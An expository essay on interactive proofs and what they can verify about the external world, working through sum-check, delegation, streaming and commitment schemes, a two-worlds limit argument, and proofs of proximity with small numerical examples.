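# Interactive proofs and the shared input: verifying claims about the external world

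## What an interactive proof guarantees, and about what

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The verifier has limited computing power, can use random coin tosses, and decides whether to accept the claim. The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Interactive proofs let a weak machine rely on the answers of a strong one without trusting it or redoing its work.

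*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the definition of an interactive proof that the field still builds on. An ordinary written proof is a limited case, in which the prover sends a string and the verifier checks it. The definition also lets the verifier toss coins, ask questions and err with very small probability. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) points out that without the coins, interaction would add nothing, and the verifier could check exactly the claims in NP, those with a short written proof.

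### The definition

Everything starts from a string of bits, x. In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues the prover and the verifier are two machines that "share the same input tape", which both can read and neither can overwrite, and x stands on it before the first message. This is the shared input. The claim under test always has the form "x belongs to L", where L, a language, is a set of strings with a definition settled beforehand, such as the set of all pairs of graphs with different shapes. The verifier must finish in time polynomial in the length of x, written |x|. The prover faces no such limit. A prover P and a verifier V form an interactive proof system for L if they meet two conditions:

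- Completeness: for each k, and for every sufficiently long x in L, V accepts with probability at least 1 − |x|^−k after talking with P.
- Soundness: for each k, for every sufficiently long x outside L, and for every prover P*, V accepts with probability at most |x|^−k after talking with P*.

Newer texts tend to fix the error rates and drop the words "sufficiently long". *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) requires acceptance with probability at least 1 − c for all x in L, and at most s for all x outside L and all provers, where s is smaller than 1 − c. The choice matters little, because the verifier can repeat the protocol and take a majority vote to make the error as small as needed.

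Most of what the guarantee means comes from the order of its quantifiers. The verifier's program is fixed first. The input x is chosen next and can be anything, with no assumption about how likely it is or who picked it. The cheating prover is chosen last, so it may know both x and the verifier's program and be designed solely to get this one false claim accepted. The only thing it cannot know in advance is how the verifier's coins will fall. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier need trust only the randomness of its own coins. Perhaps it must also trust the mathematics, since Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several proof systems with errors in their published analysis or design, one of which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash.

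Soundness against every prover, however powerful, is called statistical soundness. Cryptographers also use weaker protocols, called arguments, which have only computational soundness. They are sound against provers with limited computing power, but a strong enough prover could cheat.

Acceptance is stronger evidence than rejection. If the verifier accepts, then either x belongs to L or something very improbable has happened. If it rejects, the claim may still be true, because neither completeness nor soundness requires a prover to argue as well as it could. Neither condition is about the external world. Whether x belongs to L depends on x and the definition of L, and the verifier has both.

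### Two graphs and a secret coin

The best-known example comes from Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of points with edges between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renumbering. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder. When their paper appeared, nobody knew of a short written proof that would always work, but an interactive proof does.

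In one example, the prover claims that two graphs on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 are not isomorphic. G0 is a path, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. G1 is a star, with edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. The claim is obviously true for graphs this small, but non-isomorphism can be very hard to see in graphs with thousands of points.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks one of the two graphs. Say it picks G0.
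2. It renumbers the points at random, say 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2, and sends the result: a graph H with edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4.
3. The prover must say which graph H came from. No point of H has three edges, so H cannot be the star, and the prover answers G0.
4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin and rejects if they disagree.

A prover with enough computing power always answers correctly when the claim is true. The claim becomes false if we keep G0 but replace the star with a second path, with edges 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. The verifier may well send the same H as before. Of the 24 ways to renumber four points, two turn G0 into H and two turn the second path into H, and the count is the same for any other path the verifier might send. H therefore gives no information about the coin flip, and the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. It passes one round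 with probability 1/2, and twenty rounds, each with a fresh coin flip, with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same device for a claim about numbers, that y is not a square modulo x. The verifier sends a series of random squares, some of them multiplied by y, and the prover must identify the ones that were multiplied. With n numbers in the series, a cheating prover passes with probability 2^−n.

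The verifier can set the test in step 2 because the input is shared. It has its own copy of both graphs and can scramble one without help. Suppose the two graphs are meant to be the road maps of two towns, and the prover supplied both. The protocol would establish that the two lists of edges differ in shape, but not whether the roads exist.

### Delegation and self-proving models

Interactive proofs work for much more than graph problems. Every claim that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, however long the computation takes. This was proved in 1990 using an algebraic technique called the sum-check protocol. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) says this covers "any problem you could dream of solving". That seems fair for problems that can be written down in full, a condition that is important for what follows.

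The most practical use is delegation. A client sends a program f and an input x to an untrusted worker, the worker returns a result y, and the two then run a proof that y = f(x). In their survey of the field, *State of the Art Report*, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) stress that the check must take much less work than the computation, or the client might as well do the computation itself. In good cases the client needs nearly linear time, roughly the time it takes to read the input. The proof covers only execution, so it will succeed even if f is the wrong program for the client's purpose. One of their examples does not fit the definition neatly, because a client that queries a remote database wants assurance about the answer but does not hold the data.

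In a more recent proposal, the prover is a machine-learning model. Accuracy figures for such models are averages over many inputs, so a user learns little from them about whether the answer to one particular question is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*) describes how to train a model to answer a question x with y and then prove to a fixed verifier that y is correct. The verifier holds both x and y. Whatever the question and the model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, its soundness error. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β when the question is drawn at random from a given distribution. On questions from that distribution, such a model answers correctly with probability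 at least β − s, because the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s.

Their worked example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Given 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and provide two more numbers, 1 and −1, as its proof. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger than 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a false answer, which means the soundness error is exactly zero. Both checks are necessary. The false answer 106 passes the first, since 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but 106 does not divide 159. The false answer 1 divides both numbers but fails the first check, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

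Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 unseen pairs. They tried three ways of teaching it to write proofs. In the first, the model imitates transcripts of accepted proofs. In the second, a model already trained by imitation writes its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts. The third is imitation again, but the transcripts include the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

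| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Imitation of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitation with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

(The paper's text gives 79.3% where its table gives 78.3%.) After plain imitation, the model was right on nearly 99% of pairs, but for more than a third of all pairs the user would have had a correct answer and no grounds for relying on it. Writing out the steps closed most of that gap. Learning from the verifier also helped, but the run took a month and four days on a single graphics processor. The experiment is modest evidence because computing a greatest common divisor is easy enough that the verifier could have done it without the model, and each new skill needs a separately trained model. It does show that a model can learn to meet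 a verifier's standard, and that standard does not depend on how the training went.

The external world plays a small part here. In his lecture, Paradise uses the word "nature" for the unknown distribution from which the questions come. This distribution determines which pairs of numbers come up, but the greatest common divisor of each pair depends only on the two numbers.

### What a verifier can have in place of the input

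For many claims, either no string determines whether the claim is true, or one does but the verifier does not have it. The verifier may still have limited access to the thing the claim is about. Theorists distinguish two main kinds of access.

A verifier with query access can choose a position or a question and receive the true answer. An auditor who names invoice number 4117 and gets that invoice out of the filing cabinet has query access to the cabinet. Complexity theorists call the source of the answers an oracle and treat it as a black box. An oracle can be a database or a human judge. A prover also answers questions, but it may lie, so questioning it does not count as query access to the world.

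With sample access, the verifier receives independent random draws from an unknown distribution and cannot choose them. For example, someone who calls random telephone numbers in a town and asks how people get to work has sample access to the town's commuting habits. She will soon learn that many people drive, but she cannot choose to call a cyclist, and if only one commuter in ten thousand travels by boat, she may never reach one.

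Total variation distance is the usual measure of how wrong a claim about a distribution is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in one town 40% of commuters drive, 30% take the bus, 20% cycle and 10% walk, while in another the figures are 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%. Each means of transport differs by 10 points, but the probability that a commuter travels by car or bus is 70% in the first town and 50% in the second. No event differs by more than these 20 points, so the distance is 0.2. (Goldreich and colleagues sum the absolute differences over all outcomes, which always gives twice this distance, here 0.4.) The distance also measures how well anyone can tell the towns apart from one commuter. If a coin flip decides which town the commuter comes from, the best guesser is right 60% of the time. In the graph protocol,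 when the two graphs are isomorphic, the scrambled copies of one have exactly the same distribution as those of the other, so the distance is 0 and the prover is right half the time.

Three ordinary claims illustrate how a prover and verifier can lack a shared input. The first is that a drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average among adults with hypertension. It concerns a population, most of whom neither party will ever meet, and a trial provides at best a sample from it. The second is that no account in a bank's ledger is overdrawn, where the ledger changes while people use it. The verifier can look up any account, but the ledger may change between lookups, so the answers need not describe it as it stood at any one moment. The third is that a certain lorry crossed a certain bridge last March. The crossing is over, so neither party can query or sample it. Both depend on the traces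 it left, and the prover may have produced some of those traces.

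## What fails when the verifier does not hold the input

A prover and a verifier can carry out most of an interactive proof without a shared input. In the interactive proofs people use for large computations, the verifier sends random numbers, receives polynomials in return and checks that each one is consistent with the one before. It needs the data only once, at the end, to compute a single number, but everything the proof establishes about the data depends on that number.

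### Sum-check on four numbers

The sum-check protocol is the simplest example of this. A prover claims that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, at positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, add up to 17. Four numbers are easy to add directly, but the same steps work for a billion numbers in only 30 rounds of conversation.

All arithmetic here is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and 121 is the same number as 24. Because 97 is prime, one can also divide by any remainder except zero, which makes the 97 remainders a finite field. The next step is to turn the data into a polynomial. Write x and y for the two digits of a position. Then

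f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

equals 3 at 00, 5 at 01, 2 at 10 and 7 at 11, and no other polynomial does so without a higher power of x or y. But f also has a value at pairs such as (10, 4), where there are no data. Of its 9,409 points, four carry the original numbers and the rest are extra. This polynomial is the low-degree extension of the data.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, which should be f(X, 0) + f(X, 1). An honest prover sends 8 + X.
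2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 8 and 9, and checks that they add up to 17. It then sends a random challenge, say 10. Since 8 + 10 = 18, the prover now has to defend the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18.
3. The prover sends what should be f(10, Y). An honest prover sends −7 + 32Y.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again, gets −7 and 25, and checks that they add up to 18. Its second challenge is 4. Since −7 + 128 = 121, the prover now has to defend the claim that f(10, 4) = 24.
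5. The verifier computes f(10, 4) from the data and accepts if it gets 24.

Each round removes one variable, so a claim about four numbers becomes a claim about two and then about one. The verifier first uses the data in step 5. Before then, it needs to know only the number of variables and the highest power allowed, and it chooses its challenges at random, independently of the data.

### What the last check catches

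Now suppose the prover changes the 7 to an 8 and claims a sum of 18. It uses the polynomial 3 − x + 2y + 4xy and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would.

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3, 5, 2, 7 | 3, 5, 2, 8 |
| Claimed sum | 17 | 18 |
| First message | 8 + X | 8 + 2X |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Value at the challenge 10 | 18 | 28 |
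| Second message | −7 + 32Y | −7 + 42Y |
| Check at 0 and 1 | −7 + 25 = 18 | −7 + 35 = 28 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 24 | 64 |
| f(10, 4) from the true data | 24 | 24 |

The cheating prover passes every check before the last. Its polynomial differs from the true one by xy, so it passes the last check only if at least one of the two challenges is zero. This happens for 193 of the 9,409 possible pairs, or about 2%, and no other way of cheating does better. In general, the verifier accepts a false claim about a polynomial with m variables and powers up to d with probability at most md divided by the size of the field, here 2/97. Practical systems use fields so large that the risk is negligible.

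MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, works through a similar cheat modulo 7 and calls the final evaluation essential for soundness. The prover in that example starts from a true sum and cheats only in the second round, whereas in the table above the sum itself is false and goes undetected until the last line. The machine-checked proof by Garvía Bosshard and colleagues relies on the same final check. The polynomial loses a variable in each round until only a constant remains, and the verifier can compare that constant with the claimed value because it has had the polynomial since the start.

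A verifier without the data cannot compute f(10, 4) at step 5. It could ask the prover, who would answer 64, and every check would pass. The messages would form a valid proof, but about the list 3, 5, 2, 8. The prover could get any other sum accepted by choosing a suitable list.

### Delegated computations end in the same check

The standard protocol for delegating computation handles much richer computations than adding up a table, but it depends on the data in the same way. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, describes the computation as a circuit, with layers of gates that each add or multiply two values from the layer before. The verifier has no time to compute the middle layers, so the prover supplies their values and has to justify them. The protocol starts at the output, and each stage turns a claim about one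 point in the extension of a layer into a claim about one point in the extension of the layer before it, until the only claim left is about the input.

A small example is the computation (3 + 5) × (2 + 7) = 72 on the same four numbers. The middle layer holds 8 and 9, so its extension is 8 + Z. The prover claims 72 and sends 8 + Z. The verifier checks that 8 × 9 = 72 and picks the challenge 10, so the prover must now show that the extension equals 18 at 10. Each middle value is a sum of two inputs, so this is the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18. The rest of the conversation is the same as before and ends with the verifier computing f(10, 4) for itself. A prover who had changed 7 to 8 would claim 80 and fail at this last step, with 64 where the verifier computes 24.

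A general circuit takes more work because its gates can be wired in any pattern. The prover and verifier run sum-check over all possible pairs of gates, with a second polynomial that describes the wiring. This leaves two points to check in the next layer. To merge them, the prover sends the values of the extension along the line through both points, and the verifier continues with a random point on that line.

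For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, the verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues runs in time n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. If someone else evaluates the input's extension at the points the verifier requests, the factor n disappears. MIT gives the running time as a sum of one term proportional to n and another that depends mainly on depth. Reading the input therefore makes the verifier slow on long inputs, but it is also the only step in which the verifier examines what the claim is about.

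*Delegating Computation* uses SETI@home, a project that sent chunks of radio-telescope recordings to volunteers' computers, as a motivating example. A dishonest volunteer could report that a chunk contains no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence without searching it. Delegation suits this case well because the project's server has the recording and can evaluate its extension. The proof would establish that the search program finds nothing in the recording, but not that the recording faithfully represents what reached the telescope.

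Recordings also raise the problem of rounding. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the protocol to complex numbers that both parties can compute only approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose answer is within a small tolerance of the exact output, and it rejects with high probability any answer that is off by more than a larger tolerance. Das and colleagues choose the tolerance for each step by working backwards from the final check on the input. This is useful for scientific data, but both tolerances are measured from the exact output on the input x. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, x itself is wrong, and neither tolerance covers that error.

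The verifier does not have to hold the input x if someone it trusts gives it the value of x's extension at one random point. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) studies a verifier that knows the circuit and can see this value, but does not know the input. With the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, that single value is enough. It remains open who would compute it. There are two partial answers, and both still require someone to have looked at the data.

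### Watching the data go by

The verifier can compute f(10, 4) before the conversation starts if it has already picked its challenges and keeps them secret. Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011), in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, observed that the verifier then never needs to store the data. Any value of the extension is a weighted sum of the entries, and the weights depend only on the chosen point. At (10, 4) the weights are (1 − x)(1 − y) = 27, (1 − x)y = −36, x(1 − y) = −30 and xy = 40. As each entry arrives, the verifier multiplies it by its weight, adds the result to a running total and discards the entry.

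| Position | Entry | Weight | Running total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 01 | 5 | −36 | 95 |
| 10 | 2 | −30 | 35 |
| 11 | 7 | 40 | 24 |

When the prover later claims a sum of 17, the verifier runs the protocol with the challenges 10 and 4 and compares the result with its stored 24. The verifier can process the entries in any order and update its total when one changes. If the entry at 01 later rises by 2, for example, it adds 2 × (−36) to the total. This partly solves the problem of a bank ledger that changes while people use it, as long as the verifier sees every transaction.

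*Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) calls the stored value a fingerprint. According to *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), the verifiers in its protocols need to extract nothing else from the data. For a table with an entry for each of the 2^128 possible IPv6 addresses, the verifier keeps only 129 numbers, 128 of which are the coordinates of its secret point. In experiments by Cormode and colleagues, which used a field of size 2^61 − 1, a dishonest prover had about a 10^−16 chance of fooling the verifier. The method also works for the delegation protocol, since that protocol also ends by checking the input's extension at one point.

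A fingerprint also lets the verifier look up an entry it has forgotten. Suppose it wants the entry at position 11 and has not yet used its secret point. It sends the prover the line (1 + 53t, 1 + 50t), which passes through (1, 1) at t = 0 and, modulo 97, through the secret point (10, 4) at t = 2, but it does not reveal the value t = 2. An honest prover replies with the values of f along the line, 7 + 65t + 93t². The verifier checks that this polynomial gives 24 at t = 2, as it does modulo 97, and reads off the answer, 7, at t = 0. A prover who wants the answer to be 8 must send a different polynomial, which can agree with the true one at no more than two values of t. The prover would have to guess which of 96 values of t gives the secret point, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/96.

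The verifier must keep its point secret, because a prover who knew the point (10, 4) in advance could replace the data with 59, 5, 2, 8, whose extension also equals 24 at that point, and prove a sum of 74. The prover learns most or all of the point during the conversation, so the verifier should keep a fresh one for each question it expects to ask.

The verifier still has to observe the input. Cormode and colleagues define a prover and a verifier who both watch the whole stream, and the running total is correct only if it includes every entry. Because the total is a sum, this work can be divided among, say, a thousand honest clerks who each process their own files and add up their results. *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018) uses this property in networks, where the machines pass partial sums up a tree until one of them has the value of the extension. No clerk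 needs to see the whole table, as long as an honest clerk sees each row. For the claim about adults with hypertension, the verifier has no such stream to observe.

### Fixing the data in advance

Cryptography offers another way for the verifier to avoid storing the data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and it is collision-resistant if finding two files with the same string is infeasible. A Merkle tree applies this to a table by hashing every row, then hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until a single string, called the root, remains. Collision resistance and Merkle trees both appear in the survey by Woodcock and colleagues. To prove what one row contains in a table of a million, the owner sends the row and 20 hashes from the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. Soundness is only computational, since a prover with enough computing power could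 find two tables with the same root.

How far a verifier can rely on the root depends on who computed it. A verifier that once had the data can hash them, hand them to an untrusted server and later detect any change. Goldwasser and colleagues mention later work on "memory delegation", in which the verifier processes the input once, keeps only the root or a similar short record, and afterwards checks computations on the input in less time than it would take to read it.

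If the prover hashed a table that the verifier has never seen, the root only commits the prover to one version of it. The prover can no longer show one ledger to the auditor and another to the tax office, or alter a row after learning which rows the auditor will inspect. Spot checks would be much weaker if the prover could still alter rows that way. But a commitment doesn't make the data true. A prover who changes 7 to 8 before hashing will open position 11 as 8 every time, and the committed data give 64 at (10, 4), so the one check that used to catch the cheat now succeeds. A signature from whoever recorded the entry would help, but the verifier would then be relying on that person and on the safety of their key.

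### Two worlds that look alike

The definition of an interactive proof rules out any protocol that does without the data, even one with other messages and more rounds.

Take any protocol meant to verify a claim about the world with completeness 2/3 and soundness 1/3. Let A be a world where the claim is true and B a world where it is false.

1. In A, an honest prover talks to the verifier, which accepts with probability at least 2/3.
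2. In B, a cheating prover acts as if it were in A. It takes a full description of A and runs the honest prover's program on it. Soundness holds against every prover, including this one, so the verifier must accept with probability at most 1/3.
3. The verifier therefore faces the same prover program in both worlds. Its own program and the odds of its coin tosses are also the same. Only what it observes of the world for itself can make a difference.
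4. Let h(o) be the probability that the verifier accepts this prover after observing o. The verifier's chance of accepting in A is the average of h(o) over what it might observe in A, and likewise for B. Since h(o) always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the observations in A and those in B.

The acceptance probabilities must differ by at least 2/3 − 1/3, so the distance must be at least 1/3. More generally, a protocol with completeness c and soundness s needs a distance of at least c − s. If the verifier chooses what to look at after hearing from the prover, the distance is between what it sees in A and what it sees in B while talking to the same prover.

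If the verifier observes nothing for itself, the distance between its observations in the world where the claim is true and the world where it is false is zero. Suppose the only traces of the lorry that is said to have crossed a bridge last March are papers and photographs in the prover's hands. A verifier that would accept an honest account with probability 2/3 will accept a well-prepared false one just as often. Better questions do not help, because the cheating prover answers each of them as the honest one would have. Repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote does not help either, unless the repetitions bring in new observations. Reducing both kinds of error to 1% requires a distance of at least 0.98 between the verifier's combined observations in the two worlds.

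This limit does not arise in classical theory, because the verifier reads the whole input. Different inputs are different strings, so the verifier can tell them apart with certainty, and the distance is 1. Researchers could therefore concentrate on computation.

The argument assumes that the cheating prover can carry out the imitation. A prover with unlimited computing power can work out anything that follows from a description of A, but one with limited power may be unable to forge a signature that exists only in A. The imitation would also fail if a rival prover answered the verifier differently in B. Either condition gets around the argument, but each adds an assumption that the original definition did not need.

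### One row in a million

The limit becomes concrete once we count look-ups. Consider a table of a million accounts and the claim that none of them is overdrawn. The verifier has query access to the balances. In world A the claim is true. In world B exactly one account is overdrawn, at a position chosen at random. (Soundness has to hold for every position, so it also holds on average over all of them.)

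If the verifier looks up q different accounts, it finds the overdrawn one in B with probability q/1,000,000. If it misses that account, the two worlds look the same to it. The distance is therefore q/1,000,000, and to reach 1/3 the verifier must look up 333,334 accounts. For errors of 1%, it must look up 980,000. The prover cannot help here, because an honest prover in A has no overdrawn account to point to.

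The opposite claim, that some account is overdrawn, takes a single look-up to check. The prover names an account, and the verifier looks up its balance. If the claim is false, the verifier will find that the account is not overdrawn, whichever one the prover names. The verifier has the same kind of access to the same table as before, but now the prover can direct it to a row that settles the claim.

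A claim about the total of all balances behaves like the first case, since one wrong row makes the total wrong and reading a third of the table may miss it. Sum-check caught a single wrong entry with one number because it used the extension. Changing 7 to 8 alters one of the four entries in the raw data, but it alters the extension at 9,216 of its 9,409 points. Checking one random point therefore has about a 0.98 chance of detecting the change. If one row in a table of a million is wrong, reading one random row has a 0.000001 chance of finding it.

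That does not get around the limit, because each point of the extension is a weighted sum of all the rows, usually with every weight nonzero. Somebody has to read the entire table to compute even one point. A filing cabinet contains invoice 4117 but not the extension's value at (10, 4), and nearly every source of facts about the world is limited in the same way. A verifier that can query only such a source needs other methods or weaker claims.

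### What needs no access to the world

The argument does not affect mathematical claims, because both parties can hold the whole input, as they did with the two graphs. A claim about the world can often be weakened to fit this form, for example to "if this file is the bank's ledger, no account in the ledger is overdrawn". The only doubt left about the world is whether the file is the bank's ledger. This can still be an improvement, since checking where a file came from may be much easier than checking a million balances.

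A prover can also prove that it knows something. Suppose it claims to know a number whose square is 30 modulo 91. (The number is 11, because 121 − 91 = 30. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such roots.)

1. The prover picks a random number, say 16, and sends its square, which is 74 modulo 91.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and on tails for the random number times the secret root.
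3. The prover answers 16 or 85, since 16 × 11 = 176, which is 85 modulo 91.
4. The verifier squares the answer. It should get 74 on heads, and 74 × 30 on tails, which is 36 modulo 91.

A prover that could give both answers could find the root, 11, by dividing 85 by 16 modulo 91. A prover that does not know the root can prepare for at most one side of the coin, so it fails half the time. The verifier learns nothing about the root from a single answer. Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, describes this use of interactive proofs, in which a prover with ordinary computing power shows that it knows a secret without revealing it. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* points out that knowing the secret can make a proof practical even when finding it from scratch would be infeasible.

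A verifier can test abilities in much the same way. The graph protocol tested one, and a verifier can test any other if it can set problems whose solutions it can recognise.

This is consistent with the argument from two worlds. That argument needs a cheating prover who can imitate an honest one, but a prover who could reliably imitate someone with the secret root could also find the root. The claim is about the prover itself, which the verifier observes directly through its answers.

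Such proofs do not show how the prover learned something, whether it is passing the questions on to someone else, or whether a file it knows is accurate. For example, a prover can show that it knows a ledger with a certain hash and a total of 17, without revealing any entries, even if it invented them all.

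## Query access: what spot checks can and cannot establish

To rule out a single overdrawn account among a million, a verifier has to look up at least a third of the accounts, even if it tolerates errors of one in three. Ruling out that more than 1% of the accounts are overdrawn takes far fewer look-ups. If more than 1% are overdrawn, the probability that random look-ups find none of them is below 1/3 after 110 look-ups and below 1/100 after 459. The same numbers of look-ups would be enough for a billion accounts with the same 1% threshold. Theorists call this kind of checking property testing.

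The verifier needs no prover here because it can recognize an overdrawn account by looking at that account alone. Other claims concern how the entries fit together. Suppose a table of 97 numbers is claimed to list the values, modulo 97, of a polynomial of degree at most 48. Any 49 entries fit some polynomial of this kind, so a verifier working alone learns nothing about the claim until it has read at least 50. A prover can send the polynomial's 49 coefficients, which let the verifier compute its values at random positions and compare them with the table. If every such polynomial differs from the table at more than 10% of positions, the verifier will find a mismatch in eleven comparisons with probability above 2/3.

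### Proofs of proximity

A protocol of this kind is an interactive proof of proximity. Rothblum and Rothblum (2020) credit the idea to Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld in *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead*. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) gave the first general construction in *Interactive proofs of proximity*. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, defines these proofs for a string x of n bits. The verifier knows n and a proximity parameter ε, say 1%. It can query any position in x and always receives the true bit. A string is ε-far from a claim if more than εn of its bits would have to change to make the claim true.

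- Completeness: if the claim is true of x, some prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if x is ε-far from the claim, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

The definition promises nothing about a string for which the claim is false but nearly true. The verifier may accept it or reject it.

Every claim that a computer can decide has a simple proof of proximity. The prover sends a complete copy of the data, and the verifier checks the claim on the copy and compares a few random positions with the original. If the original is ε-far from satisfying the claim, any copy that passes the check differs from the original in more than εn places, so about 1/ε comparisons are likely to find a difference. This saves look-ups, but the verifier still has to receive n bits and do the whole computation.

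Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson shortened the message. Their protocol works for every claim in NC, the class of problems, such as sorting a list or adding up a table, that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The verifier makes roughly √n queries and receives roughly √n bits, in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log n. For a million positions, that is about 1,000 queries and 1,000 bits. The verifier can also make fewer queries and receive more bits, or the reverse, as long as the product of the two stays close to n. It could make 10,000 queries and receive 100 bits, or make 100 queries and receive 10,000 bits. With ε at 1%, it can't go much below 100 queries.

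These figures are orders of magnitude, and the theorem leaves out factors that matter at this size. The square of log n is about 400 when n is a million, so the general protocol could easily take more work than reading the table. The theorem is useful for showing how the work grows with n. Rothblum and Rothblum reduced the excess in the product to a power of log n, and in June 2026 they corrected an error that other researchers had found in their protocol. They note that, under a reasonable cryptographic assumption, the product must be at least proportional to n for some claims in NC, so nobody can do much better.

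The best results also require many rounds. With two rounds, the protocol of Rothblum and colleagues needs about n^(3/4) queries and as many bits of communication, or about 32,000 of each for a million positions. They also show that for some natural claims, no two-round protocol can make the total number of queries and bits much smaller than √n.

### Many equations in place of one

The general protocol begins with delegation, in which the verifier needs no data until the end. Delegation leaves the verifier with one equation about the extension of the data, such as f(10, 4) = 24. A verifier that holds the data would compute the left side. A verifier with only a few look-ups can't, and it can't spot-check the equation either, because a table that violates the equation may differ in only one entry from a table that satisfies it.

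As Goldreich explains, the solution is to run the delegation protocol many times in parallel and collect many equations. Suppose the true table has a million bits and is far from the claim, meaning that the claim is false for every table within ten bit changes of it. There are about 3 × 10^53 such tables. If each satisfies the equation from one run with probability at most 1/2, then it satisfies all the equations from 200 runs with probability at most 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. The chance that at least one of them satisfies every equation is therefore less than one in a million. Any table that satisfies all 200 equations thus almost certainly differs from the true table in more than ten places, and random look-ups could find one of these differences.

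This also explains the trade-off between runs and look-ups. After 200 runs, the verifier may have to detect as few as eleven wrong positions in a million, which takes on the order of 100,000 look-ups. After 11,500 runs, it can rule out every table within 1,000 changes, so on the order of 1,000 look-ups are enough.

We still need to check that the data are close to satisfying the equations. We can show how this works for one equation, f(10, 4) = 24, using the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7. We arrange them in a grid with 3 and 5 in the upper row and 2 and 7 in the lower.

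1. The prover extends each row to the point 4 and sends the results. An honest prover sends 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 for the upper row and 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 for the lower.
2. The verifier checks these against the equation. The line that equals 11 at 0 and 22 at 1 reaches 121 at 10, which is 24 modulo 97.
3. The verifier picks random multipliers, say 3 and 5, and asks for three times the upper row plus five times the lower. An honest prover sends 19, 50.
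4. The verifier checks that the combined row extends to 3 × 11 + 5 × 22 = 143 at the point 4. It does, since 19 + 31 × 4 = 143.
5. The verifier picks a random position in the combined row, say the second, and looks up the two numbers that went into it. They are 5 and 7, and 3 × 5 + 5 × 7 = 50.

A prover that has changed the 7 to an 8 must convince the verifier that f(10, 4) = 64. It can send 11 and 26, then 19 and 55, and pass every check before the last. In the last check, the verifier accepts if it picks the first position and rejects if it picks the second, where it computes 50 but the prover sent 55.

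In a grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, one wrong entry would spoil only one of the thousand numbers in a combined row, and each spot check would take a thousand look-ups. Mixing the rows therefore doesn't reduce the number of look-ups needed to find a lone error. It does reduce communication, because the prover sends one row instead of the whole grid. The verifier doesn't know how the errors are spread, so it has to guess. If they sit in a few rows, it should combine many rows and check few positions, and if they are scattered, it should do the opposite. Using grids with more dimensions, and a round of mixing for each dimension, brings both look-ups and communication down from n^(3/4) towards √n.

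### What "close to true" is worth

When a proof of proximity succeeds, the user learns that the data are probably within εn changes of some data for which the claim holds. How useful this is depends on the claim. The table below uses a million entries and an ε of 1%.

| Claim | What acceptance supports |
|---|---|
| No account is overdrawn | At most 10,000 accounts are overdrawn |
| Exactly 600,000 voters said yes | Between 590,000 and 610,000 said yes |
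| The balances add up to £5 billion | Nothing, if a balance can be any amount |
| The number of ones is even | Nothing |

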